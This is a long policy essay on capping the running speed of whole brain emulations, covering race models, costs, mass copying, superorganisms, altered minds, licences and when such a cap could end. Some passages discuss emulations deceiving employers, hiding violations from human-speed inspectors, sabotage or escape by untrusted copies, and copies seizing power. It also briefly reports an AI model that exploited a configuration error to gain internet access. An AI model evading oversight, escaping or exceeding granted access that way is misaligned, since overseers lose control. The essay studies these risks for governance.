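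A threat to respond in kind works only if the response comes in time. If B needed 60 days to discover that A had sped up its emulations and to speed up its own, it might still catch up with A's emulations running at 5×, but at 1,000× it could be too late. Mutual threats could therefore preserve a cap while hardware keeps emulations slow, but fail once the hardware improves.

If A mainly fears that fast emulations would escape its control, it prefers to keep the cap as long as B does. With these numbers, it should keep the cap if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections would then help even without punishment, by showing each state that the other was complying. Which situation applies depends on what each government believes about the danger, and those beliefs may differ. If A fears losing control but knows that B mainly wants to win, A expects B to break the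 cap and breaks it too.

### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. They say the model also applies to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a speed cap, *s* can represent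 how closely a team keeps to the cap, since running faster improves its chance of winning and raises the danger.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also takes on an extra risk of ε in the one race out of *n* that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

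| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this case. A wider range of capability makes it less likely, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. As the range, μ, approaches zero, the teams take no precautions at all. In strictly sequential work, speed would matter more than skill, since an emulation at 1,000× would beat a much more talented one at 1×. The model therefore predicts that rivals in such a race would ignore a cap that nobody enforced.

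Most surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to be careful with their records, because rivals could learn from them how close the race was. They could publish whether each operator was obeying the cap and keep its progress confidential, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

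The model leaves out regulators and penalties, and each team chooses its safety level only once. It also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly. An operator who thought fast emulations were harmless would run them fast even without rivals.

### The price of an emulated hour

All of these arguments assume that fast emulations would be worth having, and the first emulations might not be. The forum post estimates that renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation running at 1× to 5× speed would do one to five hours of work in that time, so each hour of work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. The post puts a senior professional at about $200 an hour, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

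The comparison with AI is even less favorable to emulations. The post estimates that a current AI model could write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours. The chips running the emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. A company that wanted fast, cheap thinking would use AI, so it would have little reason to break a cap on emulations. The post argues that emulations would have an advantage only in work that specifically needs a human mind.

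But the lower figure of $8,000 requires running at 5×. Under a strict 1× cap, an hour of work would cost $40,000, so companies that did need emulations could save up to 80 per cent by breaking the cap. If the true speed ceiling is a little over 2×, they would save just over half.

High prices would also matter less to a government than to a company. Running one emulation day and night at 5× for two years would cost about $700 million and produce ten years of sequential thought. That price is a little over twice what Spread Networks paid for its cable, and small for a weapons programme. But a government would pay it only if it needed a particular person's mind or if AI could not do the work.

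The price would also fall. If the 30 per cent annual decline in computing costs that Aguirre cites continued and also applied to memory, an emulated hour would cost about $200 after 15 years. Emulations may not arrive until long after that, but AI would get cheaper over the same period, so the commercial motive might stay weak. It would be stronger if governments restricted AI and left emulations as the main source of fast thinking.

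### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies are the nearest real example of rivals who believe that going slower would be safer. In 2026 they showed some restraint, but most of it was brief. In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy on when to hold back development, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead when capabilities are public.

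The companies' public position changed in September. On the 12th, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for one, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI had put off its sale for the year.

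Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October with tighter security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported.

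On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, which makes it a better example of a company slowing down before something goes wrong than OpenAI's pause. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares eleven days before the announcement, so it could easily afford the delay.

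Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times longer than the wait his company accepted alone. OpenAI made a similar request the same day. It called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. As of early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law on the subject.

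These requests are consistent with each side being willing to hold back if it could rely on the others to do the same. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has a less flattering explanation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Ya Libnan quotes his objection that the rules impose fixed costs.

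A speed cap would raise the same problem, because a small operator might pay nearly as much as a large one for inspections and signed records. But the cap would also help small operators. Sandberg points out that those who can't afford the fastest systems fall further behind in a race for speed, and an effective cap would stop richer rivals from buying faster minds.

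## What a cap leaves uncontrolled

Even if inspections worked and every emulation ran at 1×, operators could still get more thinking by running more copies or by altering an emulation to think better at the same speed. The emulated person might also be less trustworthy than the safety argument assumes. The cap would not apply to de novo AI.

### A thousand copies at human speed

If cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson argues, the hardware that would run one emulation at 1,000× could instead run 1,000 copies at 1×. Both do the same amount of thinking in a year. The copies take longer to finish a project only if some of its steps depend on earlier ones, and Amdahl's law gives the delay. If a share *s* of the work is strictly sequential and *N* copies divide the rest equally, they finish 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as one copy.

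Suppose a project would take one emulation ten years at 1×, and a tenth of the work is strictly sequential. That tenth takes a year however many copies there are. A thousand copies could finish the other nine years of work in a little over three days, so the whole project would take a year and three days, about 9.9 times as fast as with one copy. A million copies would save only those three days. One emulation at 1,000× would finish everything in under four days.

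| Share of the work that is sequential | 1,000 copies at 1× | Unlimited copies at 1× | One emulation at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times sooner | no limit | 1,000 times sooner |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 1,000 times |

The gains from speed and copying also multiply. If the cap were 5× instead of 1×, the thousand copies would finish the ten-year project about 50 times sooner.

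Some of the work that worries regulators can be done almost entirely in parallel. A thousand copies looking for loopholes in a draft rule can each test a different reading, and during a public consultation they would do as much work as one emulation running at 1,000×. The cap would stop any of them from spending subjective decades building a strategy on what the others found. It therefore slows long chains of reasoning but leaves an operator free to assemble what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

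Amdahl's law gives the best case for copies, because it leaves out the time they spend explaining their work to one another. Hardware would also limit the number of copies at first. The LessWrong forum post on emulation costs estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s, which could run 2,000 detailed emulations if they did nothing else. A thousand copies of one engineer would occupy half of those chips. By the same figures, the nine million chips needed to do the arithmetic for one emulation at 1,000× would have enough memory for only about 450 copies. Distillation would remove this limit. If a distilled copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, 20,000 H100s could run about 2,600 copies at 1×, counting arithmetic alone.

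### Copies that cooperate completely

The number of copies matters more if they work together. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour copies that cooperate without reservation. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is willing to give up its existence for the group's aims.

Such a group can always work at its best. An operator saves an emulation's state when it is rested and concentrating, starts a copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Twenty-four fresh copies, run one after another for an hour each, would do 24 good hours of work a day on hardware that runs one emulation at 1×. Shulman thinks the method could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Most people would object to being deleted after every task, so the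 gain would go to emulations that did not mind. Shulman thinks some people's existing views would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

Superorganisms could also be uniformly loyal. An operator can run saved states through psychological tests and staged situations, then make as many copies as needed of one that passes. If a fresh copy soon replaces each working one, none has time to change its mind. A government could staff its army, civil service and police this way, with as many officers as there are residents, and never run an emulation faster than a person.

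Shulman expects these advantages to spread through competition. In an unregulated market, operators would keep making copies until an emulation's wages only just paid for its hardware, and a group that was even modestly more productive could then outbid the rest for chips. A state that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. Superorganisms would also be more dangerous in war. A first strike might destroy the enemy completely but provoke retaliation that destroyed 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would see a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas members of a superorganism would see losses that new hardware could replace.

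Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that in evolution and in human organisations, small groups often share values closely but large ones rarely do, which suggests that sharing values is hard at scale. Copies that keep restarting from one saved state would also innovate slowly as a group, because there may be no easy way to merge their minds and pool what they learn in different jobs. He thinks contracts and property rights would deliver most of the gains more easily. For example, an emulation could agree, before its operator created it, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

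These objections apply mainly to the idea that a superorganism could take over a whole civilisation. Hanson accepts that all the workers doing some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a little more easily as a result. A thousand such copies could be enough to overwhelm a regulator.

A speed cap would slow the training of emulations, but it would not limit how quickly operators could copy a trained emulation. In a 2008 post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman predicted that investors would pay to educate a single emulation and then copy the graduate, and that the education would probably run at very high speed even if most emulations did not. Under a 1× cap, a three-year course would take three calendar years, but the operator could then make as many copies of the graduate as the hardware allowed.

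### What a limit on numbers would add

The 2008 post also explains why the number of emulations is a political problem as well as an economic one. Shulman imagines a data centre with millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, who all specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another emulation, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that their landlord will soon delete them for not paying rent. They are skilled and closely knit, and they might fight. Shulman argues that the power to act politically or violently often depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on who legally owns the capital. If owners could make the Alices obedient enough to accept deletion, somebody could use an equally obedient population to seize power.

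A legislature could limit numbers in two ways. It could restrict how many emulations each operator runs, which, combined with a speed cap, would limit the operator's total thinking. An operator with ten emulations at 1× could get at most ten subjective years of work in a calendar year. Or it could restrict how many copies anyone makes of a particular person. An operator could still run a thousand emulations of a thousand different people, but they would have a thousand sets of loyalties, so this limit would mainly affect Shulman's superorganisms. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with little confidence, that a larger initial population of emulations may be safer. If they are right, a limit on copies per person would be better than a limit on the total.

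Either limit would have to count the copies run over a period as well as those running at once. An operator who runs 24 one-hour copies in succession never has more than one running, so a limit on simultaneous copies would not prevent the operator from always working from a peak state.

The number of emulations would be easier to police than their speed, at least for detailed ones. Inspectors could use a register of chips to work out the most emulations an owner could run, without access to the program. By the forum post's lowest estimate, a detailed emulation fills the memory of 10,000 H100s, so the owner of 20,000 could run two at most. The method would fail for distilled copies, which might need only eight chips each.

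Operators would probably resist a limit on the number of emulations more strongly than a speed cap. A speed cap leaves their total output nearly unchanged if the work divides well among many emulations, while a limit on numbers reduces output in every kind of work. Shulman warns that national rules against copying could be so costly that other states would refuse to adopt them.

Governments might also want copies to enforce treaties. Shulman describes joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side. The copies would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public to prevent hidden codes, and the teams would regularly return to a saved state, so they would remember nothing that a rival could use in an attack. Such teams could check compliance with a speed cap inside a foreign data centre without carrying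 away its secrets. A strict limit on the number of copies would rule them out unless it allowed for official inspectors.

### Altered minds at 1×

An operator who keeps to 1× can still make an emulation better at thinking. Shulman suggests altering the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but the operator can delete the failures and copy the few that succeed. The operator can also teach thousands of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best as the starting point for the next round.

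Suppose randomly altered copies of an emulation score the same on average as the original, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 1,000 copies would then typically score about 3.2 points above that average. If the gains were real and kept adding up, ten rounds of altering copies of the previous winner would raise the score by about 32 points. In practice, some of each winner's margin would be luck, and the easy gains would run out. If a one-day test is enough, ten rounds take ten days at 1×. If the operator needs a year of each copy's subjective time to judge it, they take ten years at 1× but less than four days at 1,000×. A cap would therefore do little to slow improvements in skills that can be measured quickly, but it would greatly slow changes to qualities such as long-term judgement.

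Opinions differ on how far emulated brains could be altered. Hanson expects only limited tweaks. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that it is hard to improve one part at a time. She adds that engineers could still improve brains by trying variations, as evolution did, and that an edited brain could quickly become inhuman. According to the forum post, small biochemical changes already alter personality, and making somebody much cleverer is a far bigger intervention. If the enhancement worked, a speed cap would not help people understand the cleverer mind's plans.

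A law could forbid unapproved alterations, and attestation could help to enforce it. Once inspectors had approved an emulation program, the chips could sign each saved state to show that the program had produced it from the previous one. An operator who rewired the emulated brain from outside the program would break the chain of signatures. But an operator who trained a thousand copies in different ordinary ways and kept the best would leave the chain intact, because the approved program would have made every change. A limit on the number of copies would do more to prevent that kind of selection.

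### Whether a person is a safe thing to copy

The case for emulations relies on their having human motives. Critics reply that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires. Most people behave decently among neighbours who are about as powerful as they are and can call the police, but few autocrats have governed mainly for their subjects' benefit. A person who existed as ten thousand cooperating copies would have an autocrat's opportunities, even if each copy ran at normal human speed.

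In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whom to emulate first. They would accept only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude anyone involved in the research, along with their families. They would look for people who avoid conflict, are happy with their lives and care more about the welfare of others than about power. Candidates would also go through training, partly modelled on astronaut selection, so that the selectors could get to know them and the candidates could change their minds.

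Such screening would probably remove the worst candidates, but it only shows how people behave in ordinary human circumstances. Shulman's staged tests could go further, because the operator can restore the emulation to its saved state after each test, so it cannot learn from earlier tests what the testers want to see. Even these tests would have trouble showing what ten years of power does to somebody, and under a 1× cap, finding out would take ten years.

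Even a well-chosen person might not survive copying intact. The forum post argues that signalling between neurons is fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules by which brains learn seem more delicate, since antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and lack of sleep disrupts their storage. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore begin as the same person and then change, as somebody might after years on a powerful drug. According to the post, the result could quite possibly be effectively drunk or insane. Engineers could also fill gaps in their knowledge with components trained by machine learning. The emulation might then behave like the original for half a minute at a time but become less human as the trained parts did more of its learning.

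The best reply is that a cap makes slow failures easier to notice and correct. Suppose a fault in the learning rules takes six subjective months to change an emulation's character. At 1×, its colleagues and family have six months to notice the change and ask the operator to restore an earlier state. At 5× they have about five weeks, and at 1,000× a little over four hours. Even if a psychologist interviewed the emulation every week, at 1,000× it would live about 19 years between interviews.

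Copying could strengthen this safeguard. The operator could start one copy and watch it for a year before starting others from the original saved state. If the first copy became unstable in its seventh month, the operator would not start the rest. Without this delay, a thousand copies started together could all become unstable at about the same time. A law could require the delay, although different experiences might bring out faults in later copies that the first never showed.

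This reply works best for faults that the emulation is not trying to hide. Thinking at human speed would not by itself make an ambitious emulation easier to catch if it had decided to deceive its employers, though it would have no more time to plan than they had to look for signs of deception.

### What brain research could give to other AI

Some of the harm could come before there were any human emulations to cap. Emulation depends on better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon points out that all three would also speed up work on neuromorphic AI, which is modelled on the brain. Bostrom had the same worry.

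A stronger version of this argument holds that emulation research does net harm unless it succeeds completely, and that a project is much more likely to stop partway than to finish. On this view, researchers will be able to copy parts of what makes brains good at learning long before they can copy a whole person, because some parts of the brain are much harder to understand than others. Somebody could, for example, enlarge a working model of a mouse's cortex many times and train it like any other AI system. The result might learn as well as a human brain without having any of a person's motives. A speed cap would not protect against this, since the enlarged mouse cortex would not be an emulation of a person.

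Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, defends part of the research. He divides the brain into regions that run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, such as the cortex, and other regions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks human social instincts originate. A wiring diagram of the cortex mostly shows what one brain has learned and reveals little about how it learns. A wiring diagram would help a great deal in understanding the hundreds of specialised circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Mapping the brain would therefore do more to explain compassion than intelligence, and Byrnes wants compassion understood first.

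Sandberg and the emulation researcher Randal Koene also doubted that the danger was large. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they concluded that emulation research need not help AI research much, because engineers might copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. Byrnes disagrees. He considers it hopeless to measure and simulate everything down to the subcellular level, so he thinks researchers must find out which details matter, and they can't do that without understanding how the brain works. Once they understand it well enough to emulate it, somebody will probably build brain-like AI before anyone finishes an emulation. An AI engineer can substitute an artificial part for a missing one, but an emulation needs the original. Copying a person might also require data that the wiring diagram lacks, such as memories stored in the activity of genes.

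The defence of wiring diagrams is convincing, but an emulation project also needs to know how neurons change with experience, and that knowledge is the most useful part to someone building a learning machine. A government worried about this danger would have to control which brain research people do and publish, long before there was any emulation whose speed it could limit.

### Slowing emulations but not AI

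If human-level AI arrives before emulations, as the forum post predicts, a cap on emulations alone would not cover the fastest thinkers. During a 90-day consultation on a draft rule, an agency would still face AI systems that could run at any speed and in any number. The cap would restrict emulations, whose motives people have at least some basis for understanding, but not the AI systems competing with them.

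In her talk, Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader builds emulations first and can run them at 1,000×, its four-year lead becomes 4,000 subjective years in which to design safety measures for more powerful AI. Under a 1× cap, the leader could run a thousand copies and still get 4,000 years of work, but no researcher could spend more than four years on an idea. If a tenth of the work had to be done in sequence, the largest project the copies could finish in that time would be about 40 person-years. If safety research consists largely of long chains of reasoning, a cap would therefore remove most of the benefit Salamon expects.

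The disadvantage of capped emulations would grow as hardware improved. Salamon notes that uncapped emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they were testing would never seem to get faster. If peak processing speed kept tripling every two years, chips would be 243 times faster after ten years. An AI that initially thought as fast as a capped emulation could then think up to 243 times faster than it, without any improvement in the AI's design.

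One answer is to limit all fast-thinking systems, including AI. An AI built from scratch has no brain time to measure, so the law would need a limit on computing such as Aguirre's, or a comparison of working speeds like the one for distilled copies. Neither method is exact, but even a rough limit on AI would reduce the handicap.

Governments might also stop developing more powerful AI altogether. According to the forum post, this is the only situation in which emulations could make much difference to the safety of the transition. It gives roughly 1 per cent odds that the world both agrees on a moratorium and finds emulations useful. A speed cap makes most sense in that world, because emulations might be the fastest minds around. But Salamon warns that emulation is not a stable state, since researchers who can design advanced AI can also do so as emulations, and sooner. Even at 1×, a thousand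 emulated AI researchers would amount to a large new laboratory that could run day and night. A moratorium would have to apply to their work as well as to that of biological researchers.

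## Exceptions to a cap, and when it would end

A cap on all emulations would also slow those trying to make powerful AI safe. Some supporters of emulation see speed as its main safety benefit, because it allows more thinking before somebody builds a more dangerous machine. A legislature could license some emulations to run faster, or lift the cap as institutions improved.

### Speed as the safety benefit

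Anna Salamon made the case in 2011 at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. She and Shulman then worked for the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later released the transcript of her talk (MIRI, 2014). In her example, a four-year lead in an arms race becomes 4,000 subjective years of safety work at 1,000×. Salamon adds that emulated researchers might take a longer view than biological ones because they could live indefinitely. Having already lived through one radical change in technology, they might also take the risks of the next more seriously.

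Salamon's conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* gives another reason to want speed. Fast researchers can do far more thinking for each unit of computing power, which favours understanding an AI system over building a bigger one. An emulation running at 1,000× would experience an hour-long experiment as weeks of waiting, so working out the theory would often be quicker. The same wait would slow any safety research that depends on experiments.

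David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, offered a more concrete plan at a workshop in Oxford in May 2023. He proposed imaging expanded brain tissue with light microscopes and using AI to fill in what the images leave out, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Later that year he discussed the plan with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the forum user jacobjacob in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). Its introduction presents running safety researchers faster, as emulations, as a third option besides slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive. Davidad thought the plan might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding.

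Thiergart also spoke at the workshop. She had cut her estimate of the time left before dangerous AI from ten years to five, and she warned that regulatory and moral obstacles could slow safety work. A strict speed cap would be one such obstacle.

### What the argument needs

The plan works only if emulations arrive before the AI they are meant to make safe. Expanding a human brain elevenfold in each direction turns 1,400 cubic centimetres of tissue into about 1.9 cubic metres. By the dialogue's estimate, scanning it within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, might cut the equipment cost to about $3 billion. But they would show little of the synapses' chemistry, and Davidad expects an emulation to need that information.

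Emulations would also have to be fast from the start. Salamon's figure of 4,000 years depends on having plenty of hardware. At the 5× speed estimated from present-day chips, a four-year lead gives each researcher 20 years, so a 5× cap would not slow the leader and a 1× cap would take away 16 of those years. A more pessimistic commenter on the dialogue estimated that an emulation able to talk as fast as the AI model GPT-4 would need 1.2 million Nvidia A100 chips, costing $30 billion and drawing 300 megawatts. He multiplied several rough guesses to get that figure, which is far above the more careful estimates of about 20,000 newer chips for an emulation near human speed.

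The most damaging doubt comes from Davidad, who says in the comments that emulations made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Another commenter argues that a copy of Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, would still know more string theory than GPT-4 if it could not learn, but could not write groundbreaking papers because it could not build one new idea on another. Someone replies that an emulated mathematics champion, copied on the way into the exam, might still solve the problems. The commenter answers that the champion had acquired the skill over months of study. Davidad thinks that memory might not matter if researchers could split safety work into short independent tasks, but he is unsure that they could. Even if emulations could form memories, he does not think the plan would save the world, which is partly why he stopped pursuing it.

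Extra time might not be enough even for researchers who can learn. One commenter predicted that a community of safety researchers with a hundred years to work would choose a plausible but wrong solution and get everyone killed. Another thought a hundred years would probably be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in a reply reposted under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that he no longer believes 30 to 50 years of hard work would solve the problem. He thinks people would have to become more intelligent first. If he is right, running unaltered emulations faster would give them more time but not the intelligence they need.

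Distrust of emulations would also limit the gains from running them faster. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, expects that the first productive emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers have altered to work better. Trustworthy emulations could do a development team's work a hundred times faster on hardware a hundred times faster. If the emulations were untrusted, people working at human speed would need to check their work for sabotage or escape attempts, but Shulman argues that the gains would still be large.

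The size depends on how much checking the work needs. For example, the emulations might pause while people review each batch of 100 subjective hours.

| Human review per 100 hours of work | Overall speed at 5× | Overall speed at 50× | Overall speed at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 50× | 1,000× |
| 1 hour | 4.8× | 33× | 91× |
| 10 hours | 3.3× | 8.3× | 9.9× |

With ten hours of review, running at 1,000× is barely better than running at 50×, and only three times better than 5×. A leader who did not trust its emulations would have to review everything they did, and would therefore get about 40 years of work out of a four-year lead.

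The leader must also use its lead to work on safety, although competition pushes it to use that lead to stay ahead. Other companies and states would then have to adopt whatever its researchers recommended. A commenter on the dialogue points out that not building very powerful AI is already a completely effective safety strategy, but nobody expects everyone to follow it.

Fast safety research may not need emulations. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* starts from the same worry as Salamon, that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time and that human researchers are slow and scarce. It proposes AI systems that match the best human experts at safety research. If such systems arrive first, the case for a fast emulation depends on its being easier to trust than they are. The case against a uniform cap is therefore weak for the earliest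 emulations, which would be slow, closely supervised and perhaps unable to learn. It would be much stronger if later emulations could learn, had earned people's trust and could run at hundreds of times human speed.

### Licences for fast emulations

A compromise would keep the cap but license some emulations to exceed it. A licence could set the speed, the task, the number of copies, an end date and the amount of human review. Based on the figures in the table, a limit of 50× would preserve most of the benefit of closely reviewed research while keeping the emulations far easier to follow than at 1,000×.

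Exceptions could be allowed for safety research and for enforcing the cap itself. Salamon's abstract suggests that many fast copies would make it easier to monitor later and less humanlike AI, and the same reasoning applies to illegal emulations. One that ran at 1,000× for an hour would have almost six weeks of subjective time to hide the evidence, while an inspector at human speed would have an hour to catch it. An inspector running at 1,000× would have the same six weeks, but could search only what the sensors had recorded and would still have to wait for people to approve an arrest or shut down a data centre.

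An independent safety agency would be the natural body to grant licences, but it would depend on the applicants for much of its expertise. A government in an arms race would in effect be licensing its own project. Requiring several authorities to sign each licence, as Aguirre suggests for licences on chips, would prevent a state from speeding up its emulations alone. But it would also give each signatory a veto, which a trailing rival could use to deny the leader the head start that Salamon's argument relies on. Rivals could sign if they shared the project and its results, but then they would already have solved most of the race problem.

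People could watch the licensed emulations only at human speed, which brings back the delays in the table. Other emulations could keep up, but if they were copies of the same person they might share the same blind spots or loyalty. Salamon also suggests restoring an emulation to a tested state at intervals and confining it to a carefully designed role. She compares this to the panopticon, a prison built so that a guard can watch every inmate, and calls it "sort of a dystopic vision". The resets would also defeat much of the licence's purpose. If the operator restored a researcher after every subjective year, which takes under nine hours at 1,000×, the researcher could not follow an idea for longer than a year except by leaving notes for the next copy.

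Without resets, a licensed emulation's values might drift. In the comments on the forum post *A world of competing human emulations*, one commenter says his values have changed over ten years and expects a much faster copy of him to diverge from him quickly. The poster replies that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The commenter answers that this is mostly because they judge the change by their new values. At 1,000×, ten years of change takes under four days, so an emulation could be a rather different person four days after it was licensed.

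Licences would also concentrate power. Ten emulations at 1,000× would do 10,000 subjective years of thinking in a calendar year, as much as a civil service of 10,000 people, and the cap would forbid everyone else from matching them. Commenters on the same post argue that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that emulation would allow larger differences than ever. One of them adds that democracies are stable partly because their people could overthrow the government, which emulations on somebody else's servers could not do.

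The post's author would emulate more than ten people early on, so that the others could band together against a bad one. The choice of people therefore matters. One commenter notes that choosing for skill at philosophy would produce mostly atheists, and that the public might refuse to be represented by them. The commenter also asks why the first group would share its position once it had power, and the author replies that he could not guarantee it. A licence has an advantage over that plan because the authorities can let it lapse, but only if they keep control of the hardware and do not come to rely on the licensed emulations to tell them when to renew it.

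The safest exceptions would therefore be small and short, with speeds lower than those used to argue for them. A few dozen emulated researchers at 20× to 50×, working on questions that people had chosen and whose answers they could check, would give up most of Salamon's 4,000 years, but they would pose far less danger if the licensing authority had misjudged them.

### What "until institutions can keep pace" could mean

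A law that capped emulation speeds "until institutions can keep pace" would have to say how to tell when they can, or a court could not enforce the cap. The law could end the cap on a fixed date, raise it in steps, or tie it to a measurement.

With a fixed expiry, the cap ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Nobody has to prove anything for it to end, and lawmakers have to look at the evidence at least once. But no one knows what date to choose. If a legislature passed a ten-year cap before the first human emulation, it could expire before there was anything to slow down, so the ten years should start when somebody first runs one. The workshop report gives Hanson's prediction that the transition to an economy of emulations would take less than a decade, but he assumes that emulations run much faster than people, so a cap would probably make the transition longer.

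A stepped cap rises on a schedule. If it started at 1× and doubled every year, it would reach 16× in the fifth year and 1,024× in the eleventh. Officials could prepare for each step and see how the last one went, and a regulator that fell behind could hold the cap where it was until it caught up. But each doubling adds as much speed as all the earlier steps together. During a 90-day consultation, an emulation running at the cap would have nearly four subjective years to prepare in the fifth year and about 250 in the eleventh. A schedule that rose by a fixed amount each year would be easier to follow, but operators would press to abandon it as faster chips became available.

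A measured condition would tie the cap to how quickly institutions work. Suppose the law allows an emulation at most 60 subjective days between the first report of a violation and enforcement. The cap is then 60 divided by the number of days the agency takes. If the agency takes 60 days, the cap is 1×, and if it gets faster and takes 12, the cap can rise to 5×. A cap of 1,000× would require the agency to finish in about 86 minutes, which is too little time for any human institution to do the work carefully.

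Given this arithmetic, when the cap could end depends on what "institutions" means. If it means courts, agencies and legislatures run by people at human speed, they will probably never keep pace with emulations at 1,000×, so a cap that waited for them would be permanent. If it includes institutions staffed by fast emulations or run by AI, the cap can end, but only after people have handed over much of their oversight to machines. A legislature would have to choose between these meanings before setting a date.

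Measurements of how quickly the agency decides could also be manipulated. Operators would want it to report quick decisions, and an agency with a target might meet it by deciding badly. Staged exercises would be harder to fake. Licensed emulations could play lawbreakers at the next speed on the schedule, and the cap would rise only if officials caught most of them. Officials would also need to catch kinds of violation they had not rehearsed.

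### Conditional limits on AI

Proposals for slowing AI in 2026 take the same three forms. Amodei asked for a fixed period, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model in its own research. OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would depend on a measurement. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* for limits that rise gradually and change with the evidence.

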